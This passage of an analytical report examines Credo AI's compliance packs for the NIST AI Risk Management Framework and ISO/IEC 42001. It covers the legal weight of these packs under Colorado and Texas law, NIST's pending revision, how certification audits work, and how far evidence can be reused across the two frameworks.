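In 2021, Credo AI told NIST that generic rules can apply to many systems for years but "lack teeth", while specific ones may quickly become irrelevant. The AI RMF is generic, so any strict requirements in the pack are thresholds and deadlines that Credo AI or the customer has added. The pack helps a company document how it has applied the framework. This record can help a buyer compare suppliers, provided each supplier also shows the choices behind its completed controls.

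### Where following the framework has legal weight

The best argument for the pack is that voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a state refers to it. Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which required companies that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company could demonstrate that care through a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. The records in a NIST pack would have been directly useful for this.

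Colorado never implemented the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk management programme and the affirmative defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine had noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The NIST pack has therefore lost its legal benefit in Colorado, and the separate packs Credo AI released for the 2024 act restate a repealed law.

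Texas still rewards the use of a recognised framework. Its AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the AI RMF as one way a company may avoid liability. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law* reports penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties for continuing violations.

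The defence in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The AI RMF should qualify as such a framework, but the defence is narrower than the summaries suggest, because following the framework does not excuse a violation that the company never discovered. The human reviews and logs in Credo AI's platform could help prove that an internal review took place, but a list of completed controls without a real review behind it probably would not.

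Even without a statutory defence, a company may want to show a court or a customer that it was careful. Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal-technology executive Dorna Moini, recommends building on NIST for this reason. Moini also relied on Colorado's provision, which the state repealed within eleven weeks. Her broader argument doesn't depend on that provision, and neither does her warning that a governance framework without consequences becomes evidence that a company "knew of the risks and didn't act". If the bank's 0.72 sat in the log for a year with no response, plaintiffs could use the pack's record as evidence against the bank.

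### The coming revision

NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version on its website as in progress, and it does not appear to have released it since. NIST will update the Playbook only after it finishes the framework, so the Playbook's suggested actions may not match the revised outcomes for a while.

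The instruction most clearly affects Govern 3, a category that prioritises diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. In 2021, Credo AI urged NIST to make organisations consider the diversity of their teams. If NIST deletes the category, Credo AI would have to remove any matching controls from the pack or label them as additions, though customers could keep them as company policy. The effect on Measure 2.11 is less certain because the instruction does not mention fairness or bias testing. NIST might change the guidance around that outcome but not the outcome itself.

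The revised edition may also have a new name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the order, still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

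Moving evidence to a new edition takes more care than renaming a pack, because a control that a reviewer completed under version 1.0 may not meet a reworded outcome. Credo AI would need to show which edition each report covers and which controls a customer must review again. In Texas the edition could matter in court, since the defence refers to the latest version of the generative AI profile. A company that relied on the profile would have to check its controls whenever NIST revised it, even if the Texas law stayed the same.

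## The ISO/IEC 42001 pack: preparing for certification

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. A company that meets the standard can hire an auditor and earn a certificate, whereas a company can follow the NIST framework without any outside body confirming that it does.

The certificate covers the company's AI management system, which consists of policies, roles and processes, not software. A platform like Credo AI's can store the records, but the management system also includes activities such as the meeting at which executives decide whether to withdraw a faulty model.

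### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Context (4): establish what the organisation does with AI and which activities the management system covers.
- Leadership (5): adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, with the commitment of top management.
- Planning (6): set objectives and decide how to assess risks, treat them and judge a system's impact on people.
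- Support (7): provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control.
- Operation (8): carry out the assessments and treatments planned under clause 6.
- Performance evaluation (9): monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews.
- Improvement (10): correct failures and keep improving the system.

Clause 6 requires an organization to have a method for assessing risk, and Clause 8 requires it to use that method. A bank with an excellent method but no completed assessments would meet only Clause 6.

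Annex A adds a reference set of controls on subjects such as data, suppliers, impact assessments and the information a company gives users. A company selects the controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. In Credo AI's platform, the closest equivalent to an omitted control is one marked "Cancelled", and an auditor would want to know why it was cancelled.

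The standard doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy or fairness. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, notes that conformity does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. The bank whose credit model had an approval ratio of 0.72 could still be certified if it had assessed the problem and dealt with it under its own rules.

### How certification works

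ISO writes standards, but private certification bodies audit companies against them. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO says ISO/IEC 42006 covers subjects including conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence and the calculation of audit time.

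The initial audit has two stages. The first normally checks the company's documents and whether it is ready, and the second checks whether people do what the documents say. The certification body BSI says one client, Umony, had a preliminary assessment to find improvements, then a two-stage audit of risk assessment, impact assessment, controls and evidence.

Certified companies then face follow-up audits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The original certificate predated ISO/IEC 42006 by eight months. It covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer who relies on a certificate therefore needs to check its scope, because the company's name doesn't show which products the auditor examined.

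### How far certification has spread

By 2026 the certified companies included Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as well as AWS, according to an article by Anda Bologa for CEPA, a think tank. Bologa calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". Professional-services firms have also been certified. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certification in August and said the experience would help it advise clients facing the same questions.

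More certifiers have also obtained accreditation. The UK's accreditation service had accredited BSI by January 2026, and the US accreditation board ANAB accredited DQS in February (DQS, 2026). BSI later gained ANAB accreditation too. Growth in certification is hard to measure because the annual ISO Survey, a worldwide count of accredited certificates, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026).

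An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has limited legal use in Europe. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that it does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published a separate quality management standard for providers of high-risk AI. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both standards and thinks small vendors may struggle with the cost.

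*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a different objection, that ISO/IEC 42001 audits check whether management processes exist but not what the staff understand. This is slightly too strong, because clause 7 covers competence, but a training record is weak evidence that a reviewer understands the model they are reviewing.

### The pack and its later additions

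Credo AI released its ISO/IEC 42001 pack on 16 April 2024, while the rules for certifiers were still being developed. In *Credo AI Launches the Most Comprehensive Governance Solution to Support ISO 42001*, Aldana (2024) recommended the pack for gap and readiness assessments, which compare what a company already does with what the standard requires. BSI's preliminary assessment of Umony had a similar purpose, but auditors carried it out.

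Aldana presents the pack alongside the platform's registry, reports and risk library, the last of which helps with the assessments and treatments in clause 6. Together, these would suit a company that has to find documents scattered across many teams.

Credo AI added implementation guidance to the pack in version 2024.14.3. The release notes are dated 12-10-24, probably 10 December 2024. Customers who already had the pack received the updated pack automatically. The release also let users attach files to any control that expects text, so a company could summarise a management review and attach the minutes.

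Credo AI also sells help from its staff. *Ensure your AI Governance meets all relevant standards* describes a four-to-six-week assessment and audit-readiness programme for companies that urgently need to meet a standard or regulation. A team could write its missing policies in that time, but it could hardly build up a history of risk assessments, internal audits and corrected mistakes. The programme therefore suits companies that already govern their AI but document it poorly.

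### Where evidence about the organisation goes

Much of the standard concerns the company as a whole, but Credo AI documents only two types of control, one for use cases and one for models. Internal audits and management reviews don't obviously fit either type.

An undated Credo AI post comes closest to explaining the arrangement. It lists internal audit processes and review by top management under "Governance Workflows", but does not specify where users file the results. It also describes a core pack with 24 requirements, companion packs for checking readiness, and another for treating the risks of individual systems.

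The separate pack for individual systems suggests that the core pack deals mainly with the organisation. If so, a customer could attach the core pack once, to a placeholder use case for the whole company, and attach the risk-treatment pack to each real application. This is an inference, so a buyer should ask Credo AI to demonstrate the setup with a real internal audit report.

The post is also inconsistent about how much of the standard the product covers. It says customers can "immediately meet 45%" of the requirements, but elsewhere that the platform addresses "a majority" and automates "most" of them. It doesn't explain how Credo AI counted. If the 45% refers to the core pack's 24 requirements, the full list would have about 53, but the post doesn't connect the two figures. Credo AI's sales page *Simplified ISO-42001 Compliance for enterprises* goes further, promising "effortless" compliance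 and stating that "Credo AI covers it all".

Even 45% would be a lot for software to achieve immediately. The post's examples include assigning responsibilities and setting up internal audit processes, which the company has to do itself.

### Reusing evidence from the NIST pack

A company that has completed the NIST pack would want to reuse its evidence. NIST hosts a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome in its framework to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, Govern 1.3 calls for processes that determine how much risk management an activity needs, based on the organisation's risk tolerance. The crosswalk matches it to ISO clauses 6.1.1 (general planning for risks), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment).

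Suppose the bank requires a full review for credit models but only a one-page form for a spelling checker. Some of its evidence would work under both texts:

| The bank's evidence | Use for Govern 1.3 | Use for the ISO clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of how much risk the bank will accept | Direct | Direct, as a basis for its risk criteria |
| Rule for choosing the full review or the short form | Direct | Partial, since the rule does not assess a particular risk |
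| Method for rating likelihood and harm | Direct, if ratings determine the level of review | Direct |
| Plan for treating the credit model's risks | Supporting example | Direct |
| Statement of applicability | Little | Direct |

The bank could reuse the statement of risk tolerance and the rating method almost unchanged, but it would have to write the statement of applicability specifically for ISO. Conversely, a set of ISO risk assessments might not satisfy Govern 1.3 if the bank had no rule for deciding which systems deserve more attention. Clause 8 also requires proof that the bank carried out its assessments and treatments, a requirement the crosswalk matches to other NIST outcomes.

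The crosswalk is a useful index but a poor basis for treating one pack as complete once the other is. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as the crosswalk's provider and warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other resource or that either text fully covers the other. The table also maps the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published edition, and contains some small errors. For instance, one line labels section B.2.2 "Customers", although other lines use that number for the AI policy and B.10.4 for customers.

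The table also starts from NIST's outcomes, so a company that worked through every line could still miss an ISO requirement that no line mentions. If Credo AI links its NIST and ISO packs, it should link individual items of evidence and note what evidence is still needed for each standard.

### What "audit-ready" can mean

On its product page, Credo AI promises "audit-ready evidence generation" for ISO 42001. The claim is reasonable if it means the platform gathers documents into a report and lists their owners. A log of approvals over 12 months is also better evidence than policies written the week before the audit.

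But an auditor has to find out whether the processes operate in practice. Suppose the bank's platform shows its management review as "Completed", with minutes attached. The auditor could ask the executives what they decided about the 0.72 ratio, then look for evidence that anyone carried out the decision. The auditor could also choose a model already in use and check whether it appears in the registry. If it doesn't, no report generated from the registry would reveal the gap.

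In their worked example for the Unified Control Framework, Eisenberg and colleagues at Credo AI leave the judgement of whether a company complies to "external compliance mechanisms" outside the framework. They also criticise ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework for focusing on organisational processes and being "too high-level" to manage the risks of individual use cases.

This criticism partly conflicts with the launch post, in which Aldana praises the standard for governing both the organisation and each use case. Both descriptions are partly right. The standard requires an impact assessment for individual systems, but the bank must still choose its fairness metric and decide what gap it will accept. Eisenberg and colleagues have a commercial interest in the criticism, since their employer sells more specific controls, but it is fair. A customer who completes the ISO pack may still need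 other controls to manage a particular model well.

The best evidence for the pack would be a customer that used it and then passed an accredited audit. Credo AI's public material on the pack does not name such a customer or mention any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the company. Its sales page for the standard quotes Mastercard's chief data officer, Andrew Reiskind, who praises the registries and says they help Mastercard control its use cases but does not mention certification.

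FairNow, a competitor, has published a more direct example. Sung (2025), in *Cielo Achieves Landmark ISO 42001 Certification with FairNow’s AI Governance Platform*, reports that Cielo, a recruitment company, earned its certificate after using FairNow's software to organise its risks, controls and documents. The announcement doesn't show that Cielo would have failed without the software, either, but it gives prospective buyers a certified company to contact. Credo AI may have similar customers who prefer not to appear in its marketing.
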